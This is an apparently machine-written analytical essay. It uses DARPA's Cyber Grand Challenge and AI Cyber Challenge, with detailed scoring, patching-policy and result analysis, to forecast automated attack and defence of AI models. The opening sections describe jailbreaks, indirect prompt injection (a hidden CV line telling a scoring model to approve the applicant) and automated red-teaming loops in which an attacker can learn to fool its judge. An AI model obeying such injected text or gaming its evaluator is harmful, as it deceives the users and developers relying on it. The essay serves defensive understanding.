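# What automated cyber-reasoning competitions predict about AI agents attacking AI defences

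## What the competitions tested and how AI defences are attacked

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has run two contests between such systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) ended in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, when seven machines defended purpose-built programs on an isolated network and attacked rivals' copies of them. The aim was to find and patch in seconds flaws that usually take months, according to *CGC*, DARPA's page on the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) dropped the attacks on rivals and moved to real software. Its seven finalists, this time using large language models, spent around 143 hours searching for flaws in open-source projects and writing repairs, as Zhang, Park and colleagues report in *SoK* (2026), a study of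 the event.

Developers now automate attacks on language models too, using one model to search for ways past another's safeguards and then retraining the target on the attacks that succeeded. Both steps need little human labour. The DARPA contests left a scored record of automated attack and repair in software. How well that record predicts the future of AI defences depends on how similar the two problems are, starting with what counts as a flaw in each.

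### Flaws, proofs and repairs in software

*Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A program's behaviour therefore counts as a flaw only relative to some rule about what the program must not do.

A hypothetical program reads an account number and a name and prints a parcel label. If three times the account number plus 11 equals 7,048,220, the program treats the sender as a trade customer and copies the name into a stretch of memory with room for 32 characters. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so the last eight characters of a 40-character name overwrite neighbouring data the program needs, and the program crashes.

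The missing length check is the vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that uses it, for example to take control of the label printer or read other customers' addresses. A proof of vulnerability can do less, since it only has to show a referee that the flaw is real. In 2025 an input that crashed the program was enough, but the 2016 final required more. LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*, part of that contest's documentation, describes two accepted methods. In one, the referee filled a region of the target's memory with random secret data, and the attacking program had to return some of it. Under both contests' rules, a machine could check the proof without human judgement.

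A patch removes the flaw. Here, adding one line that cuts any name to 32 characters before copying it would be enough. Bad patches are just as easy to write. If a patch rejects only the 40-character name used in the proof, every other long name still works as an attack. Deleting the trade branch stops the attack completely, but trade customers no longer get their labels. The 2016 referee guarded against this loss of function with "polls", which LegitBS's *CGC glossary* describes as exchanges with the program that exercise behaviour "that must not be patched out". Polls tested availability, meaning how far a defended system still does its job at normal speed.

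The 2016 machines relied on two methods to find flaws. One was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for signs of a flaw. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sends streams of random characters to another program. Every fuzzer needs a bug oracle, the survey's term for a program that decides whether a given run broke the security policy. Early oracles checked only for crashes.

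A fuzzer would have a hard time finding the crash in the label printer, because only one account number leads to the trade branch. If the account number can take any of 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, trying them all at a thousand runs a second takes about fifty days. Once the fuzzer reaches that branch, almost any long name causes the crash.

Symbolic execution has the opposite strengths. It runs the program on unknowns instead of actual values and keeps a formula for each path through the code, recording the conditions an input must meet to follow that path (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, 2016). A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. For the label printer, the account number becomes an unknown *a*, the path into the trade branch has the condition 3*a* + 11 = 7,048,220, and the solver returns 2,349,403 at once. Symbolic execution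 struggles with code that branches often. If the printer treats capital and small letters differently, each character doubles the number of paths, and a 32-character name produces 2³² of them. This growth, called path explosion, limits exhaustive symbolic execution to small programs.

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. The tool fuzzes until it gets stuck, solves for an input that passes the check blocking it, and then resumes fuzzing. On programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round, fuzzing alone crashed 68, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and the combination crashed 77. Run separately, the two methods crashed 71 different programs, so combining them added six. Fuzzing, which needs less computation, accounted for most of the crashes.

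### What defends a model and what gets past it

A language model's behaviour comes from training, so a programmer can't fix a flaw in it by adding a missing line of code. Developers instead defend the model in layers. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models, filter its inputs and outputs. If the model works as an agent, acting through tools such as a browser or an email account, developers can also limit what those tools may do. In this setting, a patch is any change to the model's training or filters that is meant to stop a known attack.

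A jailbreak is an input, typed by the attacker, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and notes that the user is often the victim. The "direct" form comes from the user and overrides the application developer's instructions. NIST lists many defences against both and finds that none gives full protection. Classifiers, for instance, can be attacked themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

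David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection will never be fixable in the way the label printer is. In the post's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may obey. This looks like SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved that problem by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because everything in its input is text from which it predicts the next token, or word fragment. David C concludes that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the system can do when that happens.

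His argument is about how models are built, and he offers no measurements. It is consistent with defences that greatly reduce the attack success rate without bringing it to zero, and a forecast depends on the size of that reduction.

### The red-teaming loop

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to learn where it breaks. People first did this by hand, and still do. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one language model can generate attacks on another at scale. NIST describes the automated version as an attacking model, a target model and a judge. The attacking model proposes an input, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. The attacking model can use the score in its next attempt, which makes the attack adaptive, or the target's developers can use it to repair the target.

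In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trains an attacking model and a defending model together. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender and a goal for the attacker, such as extracting private data. The attacker may alter one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It tests different versions on the defender, observes the results, and submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not have mounted, and these earn no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the task, and training updates both. Requiring the defender to finish its task probably serves the same purpose as the polls in the 2016 competition, because a model that stopped at every odd sentence would be safe but useless.

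The software analogy is weakest when judging whether an attack worked. A crash is easy to recognise, but whether an answer is harmful can be a matter of opinion. *AdversaBench* uses several models as judges and sends split decisions to a further one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists its reliance on automated judging as a limitation, since human evaluation would have been preferable but some of the goals take specialist knowledge to assess. A lenient judge does more damage in a loop than in a one-off test, because an attacker trained on its verdicts can learn to fool the judge instead of finding the target's real weaknesses.

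This is less of a problem for prompt injection. A program can check whether an agent deleted a folder or sent a secret to the wrong address, much as the 2016 referee checked for its planted data. So the contests are probably a better guide to attacks on agents than to jailbreaks, though this too is an inference from how the scoring works.

### Three measures of who is ahead

The phrase "offence–defence balance" comes from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains it as the investment each side needs to win, relative to the other. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars of cyber conflict tend to think attackers have the advantage but have reached no consensus. Rebecca Slayton argues in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that the belief that attackers have the advantage rests on no clear concept or measurement of the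 balance. At least three quantities can be measured for automated attackers and defenders.

One measure is success per attempt. A published "attack success rate" can mean either the share of single attempts that work or, as in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, the share of test cases on which at least one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A defence that fails against 1% of attempts would therefore fail against about 63% of attackers who make 100 attempts. Attackers who learn from failure do better. Wallace and colleagues found that refining one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

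An attacker's cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, *p*. If each attempt costs five cents and 1% succeed, a working attack costs five dollars on average. The equivalent for a defender is the cost of a working repair. The nearest figure from 2025 is the average of about $152 per competition task reported in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), but the cost per working repair could be quite different.

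Another measure is the time from discovery to working repair. According to DARPA, the 2025 teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Outside a contest, the repair isn't complete until the patch is in place.

These measures can rank the same defences differently. Suppose there are two defences, and each attempt to break either one costs a dollar. The first fails once in 100 attempts, and its owner repairs it within an hour. The second fails once in 1,000 attempts, and repair takes 30 days. Breaking the first costs $100 on average, and breaking the second costs $1,000. If a working attack can be reused 1,000 times a day until the repair, the attacker gets about 42 uses against the first defence, at $2.40 each, and 30,000 against the second, at about three cents each. The second defence is therefore far worse in practice, even though it scores better on success per attempt and cost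 per success.

Even together, these three measures can mislead, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, an infinite cost per success and nothing to repair. They are meaningful only alongside availability, which for a model is its usefulness on legitimate requests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in hacking contests and found that the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant once a defence counted only if it kept the service running. The paper interprets this as near-parity, but a non-significant difference can also mean that there were too few matches to tell.

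*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a mathematical reason not to rely on any single measure of speed. In its model, the number of exploits stays bounded only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. The slower of those two rates sets the limit, so speeding up the faster one helps little. In the paper's numerical example, AI accelerates both attackers and defenders, patching improves, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits grows without bound. The example illustrates a mechanism, and real rates could either meet the condition or fail it.

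The question to forecast is which side gains more from each further dollar and hour when both sides of model red-teaming are automated, and under what conditions. For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe gave a well-known partial answer in 2019. They argued that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, since a defender who keeps looking eventually finds the flaws an attacker could have used. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that this helps only organisations that spend the money. The argument also requires a limited supply of flaws that a defender can find and fix. The label printer has one flaw, but David C holds that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase a prompt injection attack. If he is right, the defender's later advantage depends on repairs that stop whole families of attacks at once.

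## The Cyber Grand Challenge: rules, scoring and result

The rules of the 2016 final set how much each successful attack and each round of downtime affected a competitor's score. This scoring explains much of the result, including how the winner could do almost nothing for most of the second half and still win.

According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, 104 teams entered in 2014, 28 took part in the main qualifying event in June 2015, and seven reached the final. DARPA gave each finalist 64 computers, and nobody could touch them once the game began. A robotic arm carried discs of game data out of the sealed area, according to Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from the winning company.

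The programs under attack ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA wrote for the contest, which gave them only seven basic services and no file storage. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the builders of the third-placed machine, reports that many team members thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible. Ordinary software is more complicated, so the results probably overstate how well the machines would perform on it.

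### One round of the final

The game lasted a little over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Rounds averaged just under six minutes and are numbered 0 to 95.

Each round began with a list of the challenge sets in play, usually 15. A challenge set was a purpose-built program, such as a small file server, in which its author had planted at least one flaw. All seven machines started with identical copies. A new challenge set stayed in play for at least ten rounds.

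A machine could then submit a patched version of any program it was defending. For the whole of the next round, the program was offline and earned nothing, while rivals could download the patched version and look for remaining flaws. The patched version went live in the round after that. A machine could also submit a network filter, which inspected incoming traffic and could cut off a suspicious connection. Only two teams used filters, which carried the same delay and could slow the program down by an amount teams couldn't measure beforehand.

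Proofs of vulnerability went live one round after submission. A machine could launch up to ten per round against each rival's copy of a challenge set, and it could tailor them to that rival's patch. Each proof was a program that demonstrated a flaw either by returning some of the secret data planted in the target's memory or by crashing the target in a controlled way. For a controlled crash, the values that two of the processor's registers would hold when the target crashed were set with the referee beforehand. Matching those values showed that the attacker could control the target.

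The qualifying event had accepted any crash, and that rule was easy to exploit. Team Shellphish found that at least one qualifying team had replaced crashing instructions with an instruction to exit. The program still stopped working, but the team earned points for defence because the program no longer crashed.

At the end of each round, each machine received the results of its own proofs, measurements of its patches, records of crashes, most of its network traffic and everyone's scores. It had to infer from the crashes and traffic whether a rival had exploited it, which was hard to do reliably.

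### What attack, defence and inaction earned

The score for one challenge set in one round was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

and a machine's total was the sum over all challenge sets and rounds.

| Term | Range | How the referee set it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | The lower of two marks, one for functions that still worked and one for performance |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival's proof succeeded that round, otherwise 1 |
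| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 + *n*/6, where *n* is the number of rivals successfully attacked |

The performance mark depended on the largest of four figures: the increase in memory, in processor time or in response time, or a quarter of the increase in file size. The first 5% carried no penalty. A patch that added 3% to memory, 4% to both times and 16% to file size therefore lost no marks, since a quarter of 16 is 4. DARPA didn't publish the penalty for going over 5%, so teams had to guess how many marks a slow patch would lose.

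*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the scoring system's designers, explains that they multiplied the terms so that nobody could win by excelling at only one of them. A machine with perfect availability that attacks all six rivals successfully and blocks every attack on itself earns 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 400 points. A machine that defends perfectly but never attacks earns 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200. A machine that does nothing earns 100 if a rival exploits it and 200 if nobody does. So on any challenge set that no rival could exploit, leaving the flaw alone earned as much as a perfect patch and avoided the round offline that patching required.

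Attacking without patching could also earn 400 points, but only until a rival found its own attack. Rivals could inspect their network traffic and see the proofs launched against them, so a machine that attacked without patching risked showing them how to attack it in return.

Round 2, which had 14 challenge sets in play, shows how the terms combined. One set was a file server written by Joe Rogers, and the archive lists every attack on it. Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's machine, exploited three rivals' copies of the file server, and two of those rivals exploited its own copy, so it earned 100 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 150 points there. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists nine other challenge sets that Mechanical Phish was replacing, which earned nothing. Of the remaining four, one had a flaw that Rubeus, the machine built by the team Deep Red, had just proved. That would cut Mechanical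 Phish's score there to 100, and the other three would earn 200 each. The total is 850, which matches Mechanical Phish's score in the round-by-round figures that fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous analyst, extracted from DARPA's data.

Rubeus scored 2,900 in the same round. It replaced nothing, lost 100 points on the file server, and apparently exploited all six rivals on the other challenge set for the full 400 points. A machine that did nothing would have scored 2,600, beating five of the seven finalists.

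### Why Mayhem won

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The points, flags and counts of challenge sets below come from Team Shellphish. A flag is one successful proof against one rival in one round. The rankings come from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by a member of the team behind Xandra, which came second.

| Machine (team) | Points | Flags captured | Challenge sets it exploited | Challenge sets on which rivals exploited it | Rank in defence / offence / availability |
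|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 | 1 / 4 / 2 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 | 2 / 1 / 5 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 | 3 / 3 / 4 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 | 4 / 2 / 6 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 7 / 7 / 3 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 | 5 / 5 / 7 |

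Successful attacks were rare. All 82 challenge sets in the final had known flaws, but the seven machines together proved flaws in only 20 of them. Chris Eagle, one of the scoring designers, said in a message quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) that the machines found unintended flaws in at least five of those 20. Most of the flaws found were stack overflows, which are similar to the label printer's missing length check. Eagle counted only one legitimate proof that worked by corrupting the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs.

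Proving a flaw was much harder than finding a crash. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Part of that gap arose because a leftover line of test code had switched off its attacks on challenge sets made of several programs. Its team, Shellphish, attributed the rest to scheduling problems that they never identified.

A single exploit could keep earning points as long as the challenge set stayed in play. Xandra exploited only four challenge sets but captured 214 flags, or about 54 per set, compared with about 27 per set for Mechanical Phish. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, written by one of Xandra's builders, describes the system's offence as average overall but very fast whenever it found an exploit.

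Mayhem placed sixth in offence despite a strong first half. In the first 49 rounds it exploited ten challenge sets, while no rival exploited more than six, and it captured 185 of its 187 flags. It then stopped attacking. Its builders noticed this in the network traffic, because Mayhem normally sent something every round even when it had no working attack. They could see that the machine was still drawing power, but the rules didn't let them touch it. fuzyll attributes the failure to Mayhem taking too long to receive data.

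Mayhem lost surprisingly little of its lead after the failure. By fuzyll's figures, it led Xandra by about 9,500 points after round 49, and Xandra made up about 1,500 of those points over the remaining 46 rounds.

Availability explains most of this. Exploiting one more rival added at most 33 points, while a round offline usually lost a machine 200. The published totals allow a rough estimate of each machine's losses. Adding up the challenge sets in play in each round gives 1,422 chances to score, so a machine with perfect availability that nobody exploited would have scored 284,400 points before any bonus for attacks. Rivals exploited Mayhem in 160 of those cases, which lost it 16,000 points, and it gained back about 3,100 to 6,200 by capturing flags. That leaves only 1,500 to 4,600 points lost to downtime and faulty or slow patches. The same calculation for Mechanical Phish gives a loss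 of roughly 30,000 to 36,500 points, far more than it could have gained from its 402 flags. Much of the difference came from patching, since Mechanical Phish patched nearly every program and Mayhem patched ten.

Measurement error may have affected some of the lower places. In the first round of a new challenge set, nobody had had time to patch it, so every machine's availability should have been identical. Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9824 for their own machine, Mechanical Phish, to 0.9985 for Jima. They calculate that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped luck, their scores would have shifted by 3.2% relative to each other, more than the gap between second and third place. Programs on the same machine also interfered with each other. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier patches fell sharply,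 and it scored 1,048 in round 40 when most rivals scored about 2,900. Mayhem's lead was too large for errors of this size to overturn, but the order from second to sixth is less certain.

### The entrant that did nothing

In two separate reconstructions, a machine that connected to the game and did nothing would have finished third and won $750,000. fuzyll put its score at 258,500, and Team Shellphish put it at 255,678. Shellphish's own machine, which actually finished third, scored 254,452.

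fuzyll gave the imaginary entrant 100 points for a challenge set in any round when at least one proof succeeded against anyone, and 200 points otherwise. This assumes that an attack which worked on one rival would also have worked on the unpatched original. Team Shellphish made a harsher assumption: once any machine had exploited a challenge set, they counted the idle entrant as exploited on it in every later round. That accounts for their lower figure.

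Both methods could still be too generous to the idle machine. An attack that failed because every rival had already patched the flaw would have worked on the idle machine, but neither reconstruction counts it unless another attack had already succeeded against the same challenge set. Teams might also have held attacks back because their rivals had patched the flaws. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, since Mayhem had patched so few programs. fuzyll notes that rerunning every submitted proof against the original programs would probably settle the matter.

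fuzyll's figure also assumes perfect availability, which no machine actually received. If the idle entrant had been as unlucky in its measurements as Mechanical Phish was, its score would fall by 1.76% to about 253,950, just below the real third place. So "third" is too precise. The safer conclusion is that doing nothing would have scored about as well as a capable machine with a poor patching strategy, and better than several of the finalists.

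Mayhem came close to testing in practice how an idle entrant would score. In every round from 71 to 94, its score in fuzyll's table exactly matches the idle entrant's.

The final's rules rewarded inaction more than the qualifying event's had, as Price and colleagues recognised. In the qualifying event, the referee tested every patch against attacks written by the challenge authors, and a machine that returned the original program scored zero. The designers dropped these reference attacks from the final because they expected defenders to keep changing their programs, which would soon make prepared attacks useless. In the final, only a rival's attack could lower a machine's security score. Attacks succeeded in only 259 of the 1,422 chances to score across all rounds, or 18%, so an unpatched program usually kept its full security score. Price and colleagues suggest that reference attacks in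 the final might have encouraged more defence and shown more of the patching ability seen in the qualifying event.

fuzyll doesn't blame the rules. On this view, a do-nothing entrant would have scored well because the machines were still immature, and later machines would have left it behind. Both explanations fit the numbers. With stronger attackers, more of the 82 challenge sets would have fallen and inaction would have cost more, even under the same formula. The result is therefore poor evidence that defence is unnecessary. It shows how much the value of a patch depended on whether anyone could attack the flaw it removed.

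### Decoys, back doors and bluffs

Because machines could inspect one another's patches and traffic, some teams tried to mislead their rivals. One team added a decoy, an easily found overflow, to most of its patched programs. The flaw could be reached in the environments that rivals commonly used for analysis, but not on the contest's own hardware. According to Price and colleagues, several machines wasted proofs on it. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that some abandoned working proofs to attack the decoy. But the code that hid the decoy on the contest hardware appears to have had a flaw that crashed the patched programs many times and lowered the team's availability.

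A machine could save work by downloading a rival's patch and submitting it as its own, and some teams had complained about this free-riding before the final. Several of them hid a back door in their patches that only they could use, so that anyone who copied the patch would also install a way in. No machine ended up running a rival's patch that contained a back door, so the back doors were never used.

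Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a machine could bluff without losing points. Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, told Vamosi that when Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crash anyway. The team hoped that a rival would treat the crash as a sign of a working exploit and spend a round offline installing a patch it didn't need. Another machine, when it had no better attack, launched proofs that guessed the secret data at random, and one guess was correct. At least twice, though, it replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring.

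After capturing the secret data, one team's attacks put the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether this lowered anyone's score. The loops got around the intention of a rule that limited the number of attacks to prevent machines from overloading one another.

DARPA had published the patches partly so that rivals could look for new flaws introduced by mistake. Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine exploited such a flaw. The patches may still have contained some, because rivals may not have looked hard. Mechanical Phish ran only a quick analysis on patched programs, since its builders feared that code in those programs might crash or clog their tools, and they knew of no team that did more. The decoy shows that at least some machines did analyse patched programs,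 because it could only fool those that did.

Patches that failed to remove the original flaw were a much bigger problem. On the file server, Mayhem's patch blocked every attack in round 4, but three rivals got past it in round 5. Mechanical Phish's patch blocked the attacks in round 3 but failed against two rivals in round 4. Xandra's version withstood every attack from round 3 to round 10, including attacks by machines that were beating the other patches. Davidson reports that over the whole final, a rival got past Xandra's defences on only one challenge set, in one round.

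### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's Capture the Flag tournament, an annual contest between some of the world's best hacking teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said in DARPA's (2016) results announcement that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

He was right about Mayhem's place. The final scores from the tournament's organisers, LegitBS (2016), put it fifteenth out of 15, with 72,047 points. The human Shellphish team came tenth with 78,044, and the winners, PPP, scored 113,555. LegitBS had corrected the scores after the event because its software had failed to rerun successful proofs in later rounds as promised.

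People who had built machines for the final disagreed about how well Mayhem had done. Davidson concluded in a talk that human teams had beaten the machines easily. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, called Mayhem competitive and noted that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Brumley ran ForAllSecure and mentored PPP, so he had a stake in the machine's reputation but had also seen both sides at work. He recalls that PPP suspected a flaw in one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. He thought people were better at deciding where to look and inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was better at precise calculation and repeating a search on a large scale.

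LegitBS reported that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Mayhem finished with less than two-thirds of PPP's score, but only 1,321 points, or 1.8%, behind the team in fourteenth place.

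## When patching cost more than being attacked

In the 2016 final, each machine needed a policy on whether and when to patch each program it defended. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, which lost the machine 200 points, or 100 if a rival was exploiting the program. A patch could also slow the program down or break it, and restoring the original or trying another patch took a further round offline.

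Price and colleagues designed the lost round to reflect real operations, where downtime is expensive, and to stop machines from defending themselves by constantly swapping one version of a program for another. Interviews after the final suggest that this penalty led some teams to delay their patches and avoid patching any program twice. Team Shellphish agreed that patching needed some deterrent, since even a simple patch can stop an exploit from working.

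The penalty for slow patches was harder to plan for. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a later account by the same group, reports that one team was among the best at crashing programs in the qualifying event but missed the final because its patches performed badly. DARPA kept the penalty formula secret so that nobody could game it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues accept that reasoning for contests where people can adapt during play, but their machine had to follow rules written beforehand.

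### Four policies

In the months before the final, Team Shellphish considered four policies.

Never patching avoided all downtime and any risk of breaking a program, but it left every flaw in place.

Patching when exploited was the best policy in principle, because one round of successful defence won back the 100 points lost while the program was offline for patching. But attacks were hard to detect. A crash didn't reliably indicate an exploit, and an exploit could read out secret data without crashing anything. Replaying the recorded traffic against a copy of the program could help, but many programs behaved in ways too complex for a simple replay. Mechanical Phish also had a bug that made it request all the recorded traffic every minute. The volume soon exceeded its time limits, so it analysed traffic for only the first 15 rounds.

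A machine that patched after attacking used its own successful exploit as the signal to patch. Team Shellphish reasoned that a rival could quickly copy an exploit once it appeared in the traffic. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give another reason. They expected the finalists to be about equally good at exploitation, so if one machine could exploit a flaw, the others probably could too.

Always patching made sense if rivals were going to exploit most of the programs. Team Shellphish assumed they would exploit about 70%. Roughly that share of programs had been crashed in the qualifying event, and Mechanical Phish was exploiting the same share of DARPA's practice programs at the time. But the qualifying figure counted crashes rather than proofs of vulnerability. A few hours before the game began, the team decided to always patch, encouraged by tests in which its patches had seemed to work and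 to add almost no overhead.

Mechanical Phish submitted a patch in a program's second round unless it had a working exploit for that program. In that case it waited a round so the exploit could run first, because a machine couldn't attack rivals' copies of a program while its own copy was offline. After patching, it monitored the availability marks and, if they fell below a set threshold, restored the original and never patched that program again.

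### How the patches performed

Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets. It withdrew ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow, a failure rate of 22%. In the team's tests on programs from the qualifying event, the rate had been under 2%.

Those tests had persuaded the team that thorough checking during the game was unnecessary. Mechanical Phish only confirmed that a patched program didn't crash when given a few fixed inputs, such as a single letter or some blank lines. It didn't measure speed, because the team's measurements had differed from DARPA's by around 10%. It generated up to three patched versions of each program and submitted the one expected to run fastest, which was also the most likely to be broken.

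Mayhem was more careful about patching. According to Brumley, it began generating tests of a program's normal behaviour as soon as the program arrived, then ran candidate patches against them and used the results to choose between the patches. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless there were signs of an attack.

Some of the patches that Mechanical Phish withdrew may have been sound. When its measured performance fell after round 39, it restored the original version of every program it had patched and lost another round on each. According to *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), it earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, while an idle machine would have earned 8,700. Team Shellphish blame DARPA's measurements. Price and colleagues instead describe an unnamed team, whose behaviour closely matches Mechanical Phish's, that withdrew good patches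 because one of its own programs was using too much processor time on the computer they shared.

Mechanical Phish made 107 submissions, one fewer than Galactica, which made the most. Some were accidental, because a timing bug made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds. Team Shellphish estimated that Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000 points to downtime alone, about half of the estimated 30,000 to 36,500 points it lost through poor availability. The rest came from patches that ran badly and from measurement errors.

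### Replaying the game with other policies

Team Shellphish later recalculated their score under two of the policies they had rejected. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, tried a third alternative, based on game theory.

| Policy | Score | Difference from actual | Place against rivals' actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch (actual result) | 254,452 | – | 3rd |
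| Never patch | 267,065 | +12,613 | 2nd |
| Patch when the expected benefit exceeds the cost (Bao and colleagues) | 268,543 | +14,091 | 2nd |
| Patch after attacking | 271,506 | +17,054 | 1st |

To calculate the score without any patching, Team Shellphish assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, Mechanical Phish would lose points on it in that round and every later one. To calculate the score for patching after attacking, they delayed each patch until Mechanical Phish had launched its own exploit, and they reused the availability scores that the patches had received in the real game.

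Bao and colleagues treated each program as a separate contest between Mechanical Phish and everyone else. They used the first 15 rounds to estimate how likely rivals were to have found a flaw. Until the first availability mark arrived, their simulated machine assumed that a patch would lose it no points. It then compared the measured loss from patching with the loss it expected from future attacks, and withdrew some patches on that basis. This method scored only 1,478 points more than never patching and less than the simpler rule of patching after attacking, although the replays' assumptions differ too much for such small gaps to mean much.

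All three replays hold the rivals' play and scores fixed, even though a less heavily patched machine would probably have given up more flags. This matters most for the simulated first place, because patching after attacking beats Mayhem by only 1,464 points, or about 0.5%, which is well within the range of luck in the availability measurements. The gain over Mechanical Phish's actual score is much larger, so the evidence that it was a mistake to always patch is stronger than the evidence that another policy would have won.

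The alternatives also benefit from hindsight. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that nobody knew before the game how many programs would be exploited, and that every team could find decisions it would change. Mayhem's team, for example, could imagine replaying the final without the system's breakdown.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation illustrates when patching everything in advance pays off. Suppose every patch works perfectly. Each one costs a round offline, worth 200 points, and saves 100 points for every round of successful attack it prevents. If rivals exploit a share *q* of all programs, and would succeed against each of those for *r* rounds, then patching everything pays only if

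100 × *q* × *r* > 200, or *r* > 2/*q*.

To be worthwhile, a patch therefore has to prevent more than two rounds of attack on average, including patches to programs that nobody ever exploits. In the final, rivals exploited 20 of the 82 challenge sets, so each exploited set would have to face more than about eight rounds of attack. Team Shellphish had assumed that 70% of sets would be exploited, in which case three rounds would be enough.

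Failed patches raise that number. At 200 points each, 78 patches lose 15,600 points, and restoring 17 originals loses another 3,400. That leaves 61 working patches, of which about 15 would protect programs that someone actually exploits. To recover the full 19,000 points, each of those 15 must prevent almost 13 rounds of attack. If the ten broken patches also earned nothing for one round before they were withdrawn, each must prevent more than 14.

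| Assumption about patches | Rounds needed if rivals exploit 20 of 82 | Rounds needed if rivals exploit 70% |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| 17 of 78 withdrawn | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| As above, and the ten broken ones earn nothing for a round | 14.1 | 4.9 |

Attacks in the final lasted long enough to make the choice between patching and not patching a close one. fuzyll's data has 259 cases of successful attack, or about 13 rounds for each exploited set. Flawless patches installed before any attack would have saved up to 25,900 points across all 82 sets, but installing them would have lost 16,400. With Mechanical Phish's failure rate, the net gain would have almost disappeared.

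Mechanical Phish's working patches didn't stop every attack either. Rivals succeeded in 68 of the 259 cases, so the patches prevented attacks in at most 191, or fewer than ten rounds per exploited set. Team Shellphish attribute the policy's failure to the small number of programs exploited. That is only part of the explanation, because the same policy could have succeeded with more reliable patches.

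Mechanical Phish would have needed far fewer patches if it had patched only the challenge sets it had already exploited. There were 15 of these, and taking each offline for one round would have lost it about 3,000 points instead of 17,000. Those 15 were also three-quarters of all the sets that anyone exploited, so this policy would have concentrated patches on sets with flaws that machines were known to be able to exploit.

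### When few programs are exploitable, and when many are

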